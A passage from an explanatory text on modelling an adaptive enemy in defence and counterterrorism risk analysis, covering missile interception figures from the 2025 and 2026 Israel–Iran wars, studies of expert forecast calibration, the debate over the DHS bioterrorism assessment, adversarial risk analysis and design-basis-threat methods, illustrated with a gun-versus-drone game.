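Each of these explanations requires a different change to the model. A steeper path would lower every interceptor's chance of a hit. With decoys, the first interceptor might be likely to miss, while later ones, fired after the decoys had burned out, would have a better chance. A shortage would leave the success probabilities the same but give the defender fewer shots. An analyst who only lowers the average from 37% to 6% is assuming one of these explanations without stating which.

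### Interception in the wars with Iran

According to the defence publisher Janes, Israel's defence ministry said its forces intercepted 86% of the ballistic missiles Iran launched from 13 to 23 June 2025. Iran nevertheless adapted during those eleven days. Forecast International's *Israel-Iran Air War* (2025) notes that Iran fired fewer missiles towards the end but hit with a larger share of them.

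The change was greater in the war that began on 28 February 2026. In *The Eroding Shield*, Cicurel (2026) counted hits for JINSA, a Washington think tank that advocates close US–Israeli defence ties. During the first two weeks, 3% of the ballistic missiles fired at Israel hit populated areas. From 13 to 22 March, the average was about 27%. In *Despite cluster challenge, Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles*, Lappin cites Israeli military figures that put the interception rate at 92% for more than 400 missiles since the war began.

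Both can be true, because Iran launched most of its missiles early. Suppose that 350 of 400 missiles came in the first two weeks and 50 came later. If 3% of the early missiles and 27% of the later ones hit populated areas, that would be about 24 missiles, or 6% of the total. A cumulative average can stay above 90% for weeks while the current rate gets worse, so a verifier should also ask for the weekly rate.

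The two sources also count different things. More than half of Iran's missiles carried cluster warheads, which scatter dozens of small bombs over several miles. An interceptor that strikes such a missile too late may not stop the bombs, so one missile can count as both an interception and a hit. Iran is known to have used these warheads only three times in the 2025 war. Cicurel attributes most of the increase to cluster warheads.

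Some of the rest was Israel's own choice. On 19 March, officials reportedly acknowledged that Israel was letting some of the small bombs fall to save interceptors. Such rationing can make interceptors seem less effective even when their performance hasn't changed. If a defence engages only 80% of incoming missiles and stops 92% of those, its overall rate is 74%. Iranian strikes on radars, however, may have made batteries less likely to hit the missiles they engaged, by giving them later or poorer warning.

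US forces also rationed their defences. An unnamed US official told Turse (2026), in *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses*, that US forces were letting some missiles and drones through when they judged that no American lives were at risk, and that Iran was overwhelming the defences with a mix of drones and advanced missiles. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran adapted attacks on US bases in Middle East* reported that in June Iran had attacked three bases in Jordan with missiles that could suddenly change course. After a strike in Jordan killed three soldiers in July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that US forces had shot down almost all the missiles and "one leaked through".

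CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* still described interception rates as "high—though not perfect" after fighting resumed. The figures come mainly from the defenders, who had reasons to publish favorable ones, and outsiders could verify little of what they reported. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* noted that the Pentagon had given only a few updates on Iranian launches.

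Even careful hit counts can mislead if they aren't divided by the number of launches. Iran launched about 3,770 drones and 1,560 ballistic missiles. Cicurel reports more than 180 hits by drones and just over 90 by ballistic missiles, which works out to roughly 5% of the drones and 6% of the missiles. Cicurel describes drones as Iran's most successful weapon and says that they evaded interception at higher rates, but on these totals they scored more hits because Iran launched more of them.

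The type of target mattered more. Of 26 known projectiles fired at ships in the Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz, 14 (54%) hit. An engineer who used the region-wide interception rate of over 90% as the success probability for a ship's defences would have been badly wrong, even for the same war, enemy and month.

Combat records are most useful for finding what a model needs to include, such as cluster warheads, rationing and missiles that turn late. They can supply probabilities only if they give the date, the target, the number of launches and the number of times the defence fired.

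### How well experts forecast

When trials and combat records don't provide an answer, engineers have to ask experts how strong a new jammer is or whether a drone carries a laser. Researchers judge such experts partly by *calibration*. If a well-calibrated expert gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

The best-known study of expert judgement, Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), used more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts on politics and economics. The experts were overconfident on the whole. They did better than undergraduates, but the more sophisticated statistical models did better than the best experts.

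Canadian intelligence analysts did much better than Tetlock's experts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between March 2005 and December 2011. Of these forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study.

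The analysts' main fault was too much caution. Events they called likely happened more often than they had predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were most cautious on difficult and important questions. In the later study *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined 3,622 forecasts, of which they could score 2,013, and again found good calibration with some underconfidence.

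In the 2014 study, the researchers left out about 20% of the numerical forecasts because it was unclear whether the event had happened, which might have made the results look better than they were. They checked the effect with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The analysts scored 0.074 without the unclear cases and 0.090 with them, which is still very good.

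Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the opposite in a broader group. He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 assessments. Statements they considered 90% likely to be true were true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and most of them would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25 (lower is better). They rated true statements as more likely than false ones, but their overconfidence outweighed that benefit. Reading about this bias for two minutes improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274, which is still worse than 0.25.

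Friedman also found that officials tended to believe whatever the question suggested. For example, some officials estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%. An engineer could guard against this by asking some experts for the chance that a drone carries a laser and others for the chance that it doesn't.

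Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 questions alone, in a survey that had no effect on policy. A manager and often several colleagues reviewed each Canadian analyst's forecasts, and the analyst had to defend them. Mandel and Barnes suspect that this accountability helped. Neither study tested the same people under different procedures, so the Canadians may also simply have known their subject better.

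### What an expert's 90% is worth

The Canadian forecasts and the officials' estimates need correcting in opposite directions. Mandel and Barnes found that changing 75% to 90% and 90% to 100% made the Canadian forecasts more accurate. Friedman advises officials that when they think something is likely, they should put the chance closer to 60% than to 90%. So an engineer who receives a figure of 90% needs to know who produced it and how accurate their past estimates were.

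The difference can change how a weapon should behave. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that the enemy's drones don't carry the blinding laser. The gun's usual mix guarantees 0.60 against drones without lasers and 0.39 against drones with them. If the 90% is right, the overall guarantee is

0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.39 = 0.58.

If experts of this kind are right only 57% of the time, it is

0.57 × 0.60 + 0.43 × 0.39 = 0.51.

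The mix that allows for lasers guarantees 0.52 without any estimate of whether the drones carry them. Trusting the expert is worthwhile if the chance that they carry none is at least 63%. An estimate of 90% from the Canadian office would be reliable enough to meet that threshold easily, but the same estimate from Friedman's survey would not.

But neither study tested forecasts about weapons like these. Mandel and Barnes scored only unconditional forecasts, such as whether a country would start a war within six months, and left out the 15% of judgements in the form "if X happens, Y is likely". The entries in a game all take that form, such as "if the drone jams and the gun uses radar, the gun succeeds with probability 0.3". People who forecast elections and wars well may not be as good at forecasting how an electronic device will perform under conditions nobody has seen.

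The outcomes of political forecasts also become public, usually within a year or so, and analysts can learn from them, but an enemy can keep a jammer switched off until a war starts. Friedman's results have the opposite limitation, because they measure quick reactions to general questions, and engineers who spend a month taking apart a captured drone should do better. His figures are a better guide to how well a commander judges a new threat in minutes.

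Evidence closer to the subject comes from Miller (2021), a study of close to 200 US assessments, made from 1957 to 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Almost 80% of the assessments that could be tested were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s, and Miller concludes that the intelligence agencies learned from their early failures. That learning took years, and nuclear programmes change slowly, whereas Ukraine's artillery lost most of the benefit of Excalibur in about seven months.

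Estimates of weapons are hard to score even after the fact. In his 1969 essay *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, Abbot Smith of the CIA admitted that when trainees asked how accurate the agency's estimates had been, his answer was "usually vague and unconvincing". He set out to explain why an objective score was so difficult to produce.

Two weeks into the 2026 war, the White House declared Iran's ballistic missile capacity "functionally destroyed". Jewish Insider's *Why Israelis are still running for shelter* (2026) describes people in Israel still running to shelters on 25 March. The declaration was a public wartime claim rather than a careful forecast, and "functionally" leaves room for argument. CIA officials and Israel later appeared to disagree about how far the missile threat had been reduced, partly because they meant different missiles, according to The Jerusalem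 Post.

Experts can avoid this problem by estimating something that an engineer could measure. For example, an expert could give an 80% probability that a new drone's jammer transmits at more than 100 watts, instead of calling the jammer "powerful", which can never be clearly wrong. An agency could score that estimate when somebody recovers a wreck, and after a few dozen such estimates it would know how to correct the next one. The estimate would also give the range crew a power setting for the stand-in, so they could get the success probability from trials instead of relying on the expert's guess.

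## Probabilities for an enemy who can react to them

An enemy that learns how often the defender expects it to jam can do something else. Risk analysts have argued for years about whether estimates of an enemy's decisions are useful. Their sharpest exchange followed a US government attempt to calculate the risk of bioterrorism.

### The bioterrorism assessment and its reviewers

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security finished an assessment of 28 biological agents that terrorists might release. Its analysts drew an *event tree*, a diagram that branches at each step of an attack, and experts gave every branch a probability. The branches included both chance events and the terrorists' own decisions, such as which agent to use and which target to attack.

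The department asked the National Research Council, which organises scientific reviews for the US government, to examine the method. In their 2008 report, the reviewers called it inappropriate to rely only on experts' probabilities for an intelligent adversary's decisions. They wrote that the probability that an adversary picks a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five of the reviewers, applies the department's method to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given one small probability to the World Trade Center as a target and another to airliners as the weapon. Multiplying these probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant, although the attackers were choosing the best plan they could find.

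This illustration is a little unfair, because any tree with thousands of branches gives each one a small probability, and the total risk can still be large. A better criticism, from a chapter of the National Academies' 2008 report *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, is that the experts' probabilities for terrorist decisions did not depend on the consequences. The terrorists in the model were therefore no more likely to choose an attack that would kill more people.

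The chapter proposes three models that calculate the attacker's decisions. One of them has three stages:

min over d, max over a, min over m of damage(d, a, m).

The government chooses its defensive investments d, such as a stock of one of two anthrax vaccines. The attacker sees them and chooses an attack a. The government then limits the damage with a response m, using only what it has already bought. This is a small turn-based game, and nobody has to estimate how likely any attack is.

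The model needs an assumption about what the attacker wants. The reviewers assume the attacker tries to maximise whatever the government tries to minimise. If the attacker wants something else, the government does at least as well as the model predicts.

### The case for treating attacks like earthquakes

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, set out to challenge the reviewers' conclusion. They define the risk of an attack as

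risk = P(A) × P(S | A) × C,

where P(A) is the probability of an attack, P(S | A) the probability that it succeeds if it happens, and C the loss if it succeeds. Their defence of P(A) has four steps:

1. A probability is a degree of belief, whether it concerns an earthquake or a terrorist.
2. Every degree of belief depends on what the person knows at the time.
3. Intelligence analysts know something about terrorists' motives, intentions and capabilities.
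4. Analysts can therefore give a probability of attack based on that knowledge, and revise it when the defences change.

They see "no fundamental difference" between this and estimating probabilities for natural hazards or engineered systems.

Ezell and colleagues also argue that numbers prevent misunderstandings. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but State Department staff had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance. When Kent asked the other authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

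They accept that terrorists adapt. If airliners carried protection against shoulder-fired missiles, for instance, terrorists would be less likely to use such missiles, and analysts would have to lower the estimate. But they say it is nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists know about a new defence or have changed their plans because of it. They therefore suggest showing officials both the original and the revised estimates.

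Steps 1 and 2 are hard to fault, since even a badly informed defender can have beliefs about an enemy. Step 4 is the weak point, because the enemy may also react to the revised estimate.

### Estimates that defeat or fulfil themselves

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives two examples of an attacker reacting to probability estimates. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they may be too difficult, so it carries out the third. The two attacks that the experts considered most likely then have a probability of zero.

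A less confident attacker might use the defender's analysis as advice and attempt whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then correctly predict the attacker's choice, even one made at random.

The same thing can happen with the gun and the drone. If analysts expect the enemy to jam more than half the time, the gun does best with optics. An enemy who knows this always uses smoke, so the true rate of jamming is zero. If the analysts revise their estimate to zero, the gun switches to radar and the enemy always jams.

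One half is the only estimate that can stay correct once the enemy knows it, but this requires the gun to use radar 40% of the time, so that both countermeasures work equally well against the gun. Analysts can calculate this estimate by solving the game, without having seen any of the enemy's drones.

Keeping the estimate secret helps, but the enemy can still watch which sensor the gun uses.

### An attacker who can do research first

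Secrecy does not help if the attacker knows more than the defender. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can carry out plan A or plan B but not both. Both sides believe at first that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. The attacker wants only to succeed, so picks the plan with the better chance.

A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has not prepared for it. The defender can prepare heavily for one of the enemy's two plans, cutting deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly for both, cutting deaths from either to 200,000.

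A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, and recommends preparing for B. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B will work. With probability 0.6 it learns that B will work, and uses it. With probability 0.4 it learns that B will fail, and tries A instead. The expected number of lives saved is

- preparing only for B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- preparing for both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

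Splitting the defence saves 36,000 more lives. The result depends on what the attacker can find out. The attack probabilities in this table are Brown and Cox's, and the expected deaths follow from their figures:

| What the attacker can find out | P(A) | P(B) | Expected deaths, prepared for B | Expected deaths, prepared for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
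| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the bottom row, the attacker uses A if both plans would work and stays at home if neither would, so the two probabilities add up to only 0.72.

Brown and Cox recommend treating the three pairs of probabilities as an uncertainty set, as in an interval game, and choosing the defence with the lowest worst-case loss. That defence is to prepare for both plans, which keeps expected deaths to at most 144,000 instead of 342,000.

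They also say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because only then might the attacker not attack. This is wrong if risk means expected deaths. An attacker who has researched both plans attacks less often but never fails, so the chance of a successful attack is 0.72, compared with 0.6 for an attacker who has researched neither.

The example refutes an analysis that ignores what the attacker may learn, but it does not show that attack probabilities are meaningless. The defender works out the 0.4 and 0.6 from its own knowledge, as Ezell and colleagues would want. A defender who was unsure whether the attacker could research B could put a probability on that too, and should prepare for both plans if that probability is above 62.5%. This threshold has a problem, though, because the attacker can decide to start doing research.

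The attacker in this example also ignores the defences. An attacker that wanted to kill as many people as possible would switch to A as soon as it saw the defender preparing for B. Expected deaths would then be 300,000 instead of 60,000, even with no research.

### When past success rates mislead

An attacker may also understand old attacks better than the defender does. Brown and Cox invent a record of two types of attack:

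| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B attacks work better than type A for both groups of attackers. They look weaker in the bottom row only because ordinary attackers carried out nearly all of them, a pattern statisticians call Simpson's paradox. The defender sees only that row and concludes that type A is the greater danger. If the defender then strengthens its defences against type A and every attacker switches to type B, the overall success rate rises from 29% to about 49%.

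Combat records could mislead a gun's designers in the same way. If the enemy has fitted smoke dispensers mainly to its slowest drones, the records will make smoke look less effective than it would be on a fast drone.

### The letter and the reply

Ezell and Collins (2011), in *Letter to the Editor*, objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of an attack. They also complained that Brown and Cox had used toy examples without proving that their methods would work on real problems. They rejected a remark, based on Tetlock's study, that experts predict such events slightly worse than random guessing. As evidence of higher standards, they cited a US military forecasting programme that aimed for 80% accuracy and 70% precision.

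Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge that only the terrorists have. They added that even a small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They also quoted an evaluation of the forecasting programme, which found that crude models could come close to the programme's targets by predicting that whatever happened last time would continue. Such a model scores well in most months but misses every outbreak of a new conflict.

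Brown and Cox are right about counterexamples, but a counterexample to one method does not show that another will work. Brown and others at the Naval Postgraduate School had built more than a hundred prototypes of models like the three-stage one, which suggests that such models are practical but does not prove that they made anyone safer. The remark about random guesses also goes too far, given how well Canadian intelligence analysts did in studies of their forecasts. However, the people those forecasts were about had probably never seen them and so could not react to them.

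The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) took a position between the two sides. It accepted threat, vulnerability and consequences as a sensible way to divide up the problem, but found multiplying the three inadequate for calculating terrorism risk. Conditional probabilities could in principle capture how the three depend on each other, but could not so easily capture feedback, as when a stronger defence at one target makes an attack on another more likely.

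The same reviewers judged the department's earthquake, flood and hurricane models to be near the state of the art, because they were based on extensive data and researchers had checked them against real events.

Officials who distributed security grants had a cruder way to limit the damage from bad estimates. They usually gave the threat of terrorism a weight of only 20% in their formula, and in some programmes 10%. Population made up most of the rest, so the money went mostly to places with many people.

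### Working out the probability from the enemy's aims

Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, agree that a defender needs a probability of attack, but they calculate it instead of asking an expert for it. In *adversarial risk analysis*, the defender describes its uncertainty about what the attacker wants and believes. A program then draws many possible attackers from that description and works out the best choice for each. The probability of an attack is the share whose best choice is to attack.

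In their main example, US authorities decide whether to put undercover marshals on all flights, and terrorists decide whether to hijack one without knowing what the authorities have chosen. The authorities score each result:

| | Score if a hijack succeeds | Score otherwise | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshals | 0 | 80 | 0.1 |
| No marshals | 10 | 100 | 0.8 |

The calculation has five steps:

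1. **List the kinds of attacker.** The authorities think there is an 80% chance that they face Class I terrorists and a 20% chance that they face Class II.
2. **Describe what each kind wants and believes.** A Class I terrorist values a successful hijack at 50 to 100, a failed one at 0 and staying at home at 0 to 50. It thinks an attempt would succeed with a probability of up to 0.5 if there are marshals, and of 0.5 to 1 if there are none.
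3. **Estimate what the attacker expects the defender to do.** Class I terrorists can analyse the authorities' decision, so the program simulates that decision as they might see it and counts how often marshals come out best. The authorities do not know how Class II terrorists would reason, and simply assume that they consider marshals about 75% likely.
4. **Stop the regress.** The simulation in step 3 requires a guess about what the terrorists think the authorities expect *them* to do, which in turn requires another guess, and so on. The authorities have no information at this level, so they treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and go no further.
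5. **Draw attackers and count.** The program does this 10,000 times for each class.

One draw might produce a Class I terrorist who values success at 90 and staying at home at 15, gives an attempt a 0.2 chance with marshals and 0.8 without, and thinks marshals 60% likely. A hijack is then worth

90 × (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 39.6

to this terrorist. That is more than 15, so the program counts a hijack. Overall, 84% of the Class I terrorists and 39% of the Class II terrorists attack, which gives

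0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75.

With marshals, the authorities expect a score of 72 if the terrorists attack and 80 if they do not. Without marshals, the scores are 28 and 100. If the chance of attack is 75%, the average score is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them.

The 0.75 hardly matters to the decision, because marshals are the better choice whenever the chance of an attack is above 31%, and it is above that for both classes. A worst-case analysis would also lead to marshals, without any of the assumptions about the terrorists. Its guaranteed score would be 72, two points below the score reported with the extra modelling.

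Rios and Rios Insua advise checking whether the recommendation changes when the analyst replaces the distribution that ends the regress. If it does, the defender needs more intelligence before acting.

The 0.75 estimate would also change if the terrorists learned the decision. If they knew that there were marshals on every flight, the same assumptions would give a 60% chance of attack for Class I and 20% for Class II, or about 52% overall. The decision based on the original estimate would therefore have made that estimate too high. Rios and Rios Insua deal with this in other models by letting the attacker see the defence and calculating a separate probability of attack for each possible defence.

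### A prediction that depends on deceiving the enemy

Their two-site example carries more risk. A defender splits its resources equally between the sites, and its chance of stopping an attack equals the share at the site under attack. The defender can move resources between the sites. The attacker sees the move but does not know the original shares, and the defender believes the attacker overestimates the share at Site 1.

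The calculation recommends moving 15% of all resources from Site 1 to Site 2, and predicts a 94% chance that the attacker will strike Site 2. The defender then expects to stop the attack with probability

0.06 × 0.35 + 0.94 × 0.65 = 0.63.

Leaving the resources where they were would have guaranteed the defender a chance of 0.5. If the attacker has discovered the original shares, it strikes Site 1 and the defender's chance falls to 0.35. The defender therefore gains 0.13 if the prediction is right and loses 0.15 if the attacker is better informed, the same kind of trade-off as in a best response to a prior.

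Adversarial risk analysis is still an improvement on asking for the probability directly. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, compared several methods on screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found that estimating an attacker's decisions is a complex judgement, which adversarial risk analysis helps to break into simpler ones. An intelligence officer who cannot say how likely a hijack is may know a lot about what the hijackers want. The method also shows how the risk changes when the defences change.

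### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

Game theorists had argued about the same issue. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) proposed basing game theory on subjective probability. A player would form beliefs about the opponent from any available evidence and play a best response to those beliefs. Levi (1998), in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, credits them with pointing out that rational players who follow this advice may not reach a Nash equilibrium.

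John Harsanyi (1982) disagreed in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. He argued that players who reject game theory's solutions ignore important information about their opponents, who are rational and expect them to be rational too. He also thought the theory can help players form sensible expectations about each other even when they are not fully rational.

Kadane and Larkey's approach would let a defender who puts the chance of jamming at 80% set the gun to use optics and expect a success probability of 0.72. Harsanyi would ask why a rational enemy would keep jamming a gun that always uses optics.

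That is a good objection to the 80%, but it does not tell the defender what to do. In equilibrium the enemy jams half the time, which makes radar and optics equally good, so a defender certain of facing such an enemy would have no reason to randomise. The 40/60 mix is useful because it guarantees 0.6 even against an enemy who is irrational or has expectations nobody has guessed. A verifier can therefore claim 0.6 without taking either side.

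Adversarial risk analysis uses subjective probabilities, as Kadane and Larkey wanted, but derives them by assuming that the opponent reasons about its own interests, which is the information Harsanyi wanted to keep. Rios and Rios Insua reject Harsanyi's assumption that each side knows the other's beliefs about what kind of opponent it faces. Enemies would have to reveal those beliefs to each other, and they have strong reasons not to.

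Rothkopf (1983) proposed a compromise in *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, with models of competitors who are guided partly by rational analysis and partly by other things.

### Assuming that the attack happens

Norman Rasmussen led a US study, published in 1975, that calculated the risk of nuclear reactor accidents from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. In 1976 he warned that the study's assumption of random failures was "surely not valid" for deliberate human action. The National Research Council quoted this warning in its 2010 review.

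Nuclear security specialists avoid the problem by setting the probability of an attack to 1 and calculating only the chance of stopping it. To do this they must define the attack, and they call this definition the *design basis threat*. Under rules that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 2007, it includes well-trained attackers with automatic weapons, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks, though the exact numbers are secret.

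The chance of stopping the attack has two parts:

P(stopped) = P(guards arrive in time) × P(guards win if they do).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that intruders need ten minutes to reach their target and the guards need four minutes to respond. An alarm is useful only if it sounds in the first six minutes. On one route, the intruders pass two independent sensors in that time, each of which detects them with probability 0.8, so the chance of a timely alarm is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. On another route, they pass a single sensor that detects them with probability 0.9. The analyst assumes that they take the second route. If the guards win 85% of such fights, the chance of stopping the attack is

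0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765.

This calculation treats the intruders' route as their choice, and the sensors and the fight as matters of chance. The guarantees for the gun work the same way. They assume a drone is already on its way, so they need no estimate of how often drones come.

The method depends heavily on which attacks the definition covers. The 2007 rules left out an airliner deliberately crashed into a reactor, and an older rule exempts plant owners from defending against foreign states. Regulators set these limits partly by what a private company's guards could reasonably handle, so an excluded attack is not necessarily unlikely. A committee can also reintroduce opinions about likelihood, without anyone noticing, when it decides which weapons are plausible enough to include.

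The method also cannot divide a budget between many sites, since it assumes the enemy will attack every site. A defender who must divide a budget needs something like the three-stage model, in which the attacker chooses the target.

### A test for what counts as chance

The dispute suggests that anyone building a stochastic game should model a quantity as random only if the enemy cannot change it or gains nothing by changing it.

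An enemy can sometimes change a probability just by waiting. Brown and Cox describe an attacker whose chance of success varies from day to day and who attacks only when it is high enough. The probability that an attack succeeds then depends on how patient the attacker is, even if the attacker cannot control the conditions.

Wind has this effect on smoke. Suppose optics stops a smoke drone with probability 0.2 on calm days and 0.6 on windy ones, and the two kinds of day are equally common. The average is the 0.4 in the gun's table. An enemy who waits for a calm day reduces the success probability of the usual 40/60 mix to

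0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48,

well below the 0.6 that the average suggests. If the gun takes the weather into account, it can use each sensor half the time on calm days and guarantee 0.55. The model should let the enemy choose the day.

Applied to the rest of the example, the test gives:

| Quantity | Can the enemy change it? | Does the enemy gain? | How to model it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a well-aimed shot hits | no | – | chance |
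| Jamming or smoke | yes | yes | enemy's choice |
| Wind during the attack | yes, by waiting | yes | enemy's choice of day |
| Broken smoke dispensers | yes, if crews can check them | yes | chance only if there is evidence that they cannot |
| Power of the jammer | yes, before the attack | yes | enemy's choice, up to a stated limit |

Whether the enemy gains from choosing the quantity depends on the defender's strategy, so the modeller has to check for a gain after solving the game. The modeller first treats the quantity as random and computes the defender's strategy, then holds that strategy fixed, lets the enemy choose the quantity and solves the resulting MDP. If the defender's result stays the same, the enemy gains nothing from the choice.

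An estimate of 80% jamming fails this check, because the predicted success probability of 0.72 falls to 0.4 once the enemy can choose whether to jam. With an estimate of 50%, every strategy has a success probability of 0.6 in the model, so the solver might return optics alone, which fails the check, or the 40/60 mix, which passes.

The check measures the enemy's gain by the defender's loss. A real enemy might have other reasons to leave a quantity alone, such as the effort of inspecting every dispenser, but a modeller who relies on such reasons is making a claim about the enemy's aims and should give evidence for it.

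In Brown and Cox's example, chance determines whether plan B would work, provided the attacker cannot improve the plan. The attacker chooses which plan to use and also whether to do research, since research raises its probability of success from 0.6 to 0.72. The model should therefore have the defender prepare first, then determine by chance which plans would work, and let the attacker see the result before choosing. In this model, the defender minimizes expected deaths, at 144,000, by preparing for both plans, and does not need to know how good the attacker's research is.
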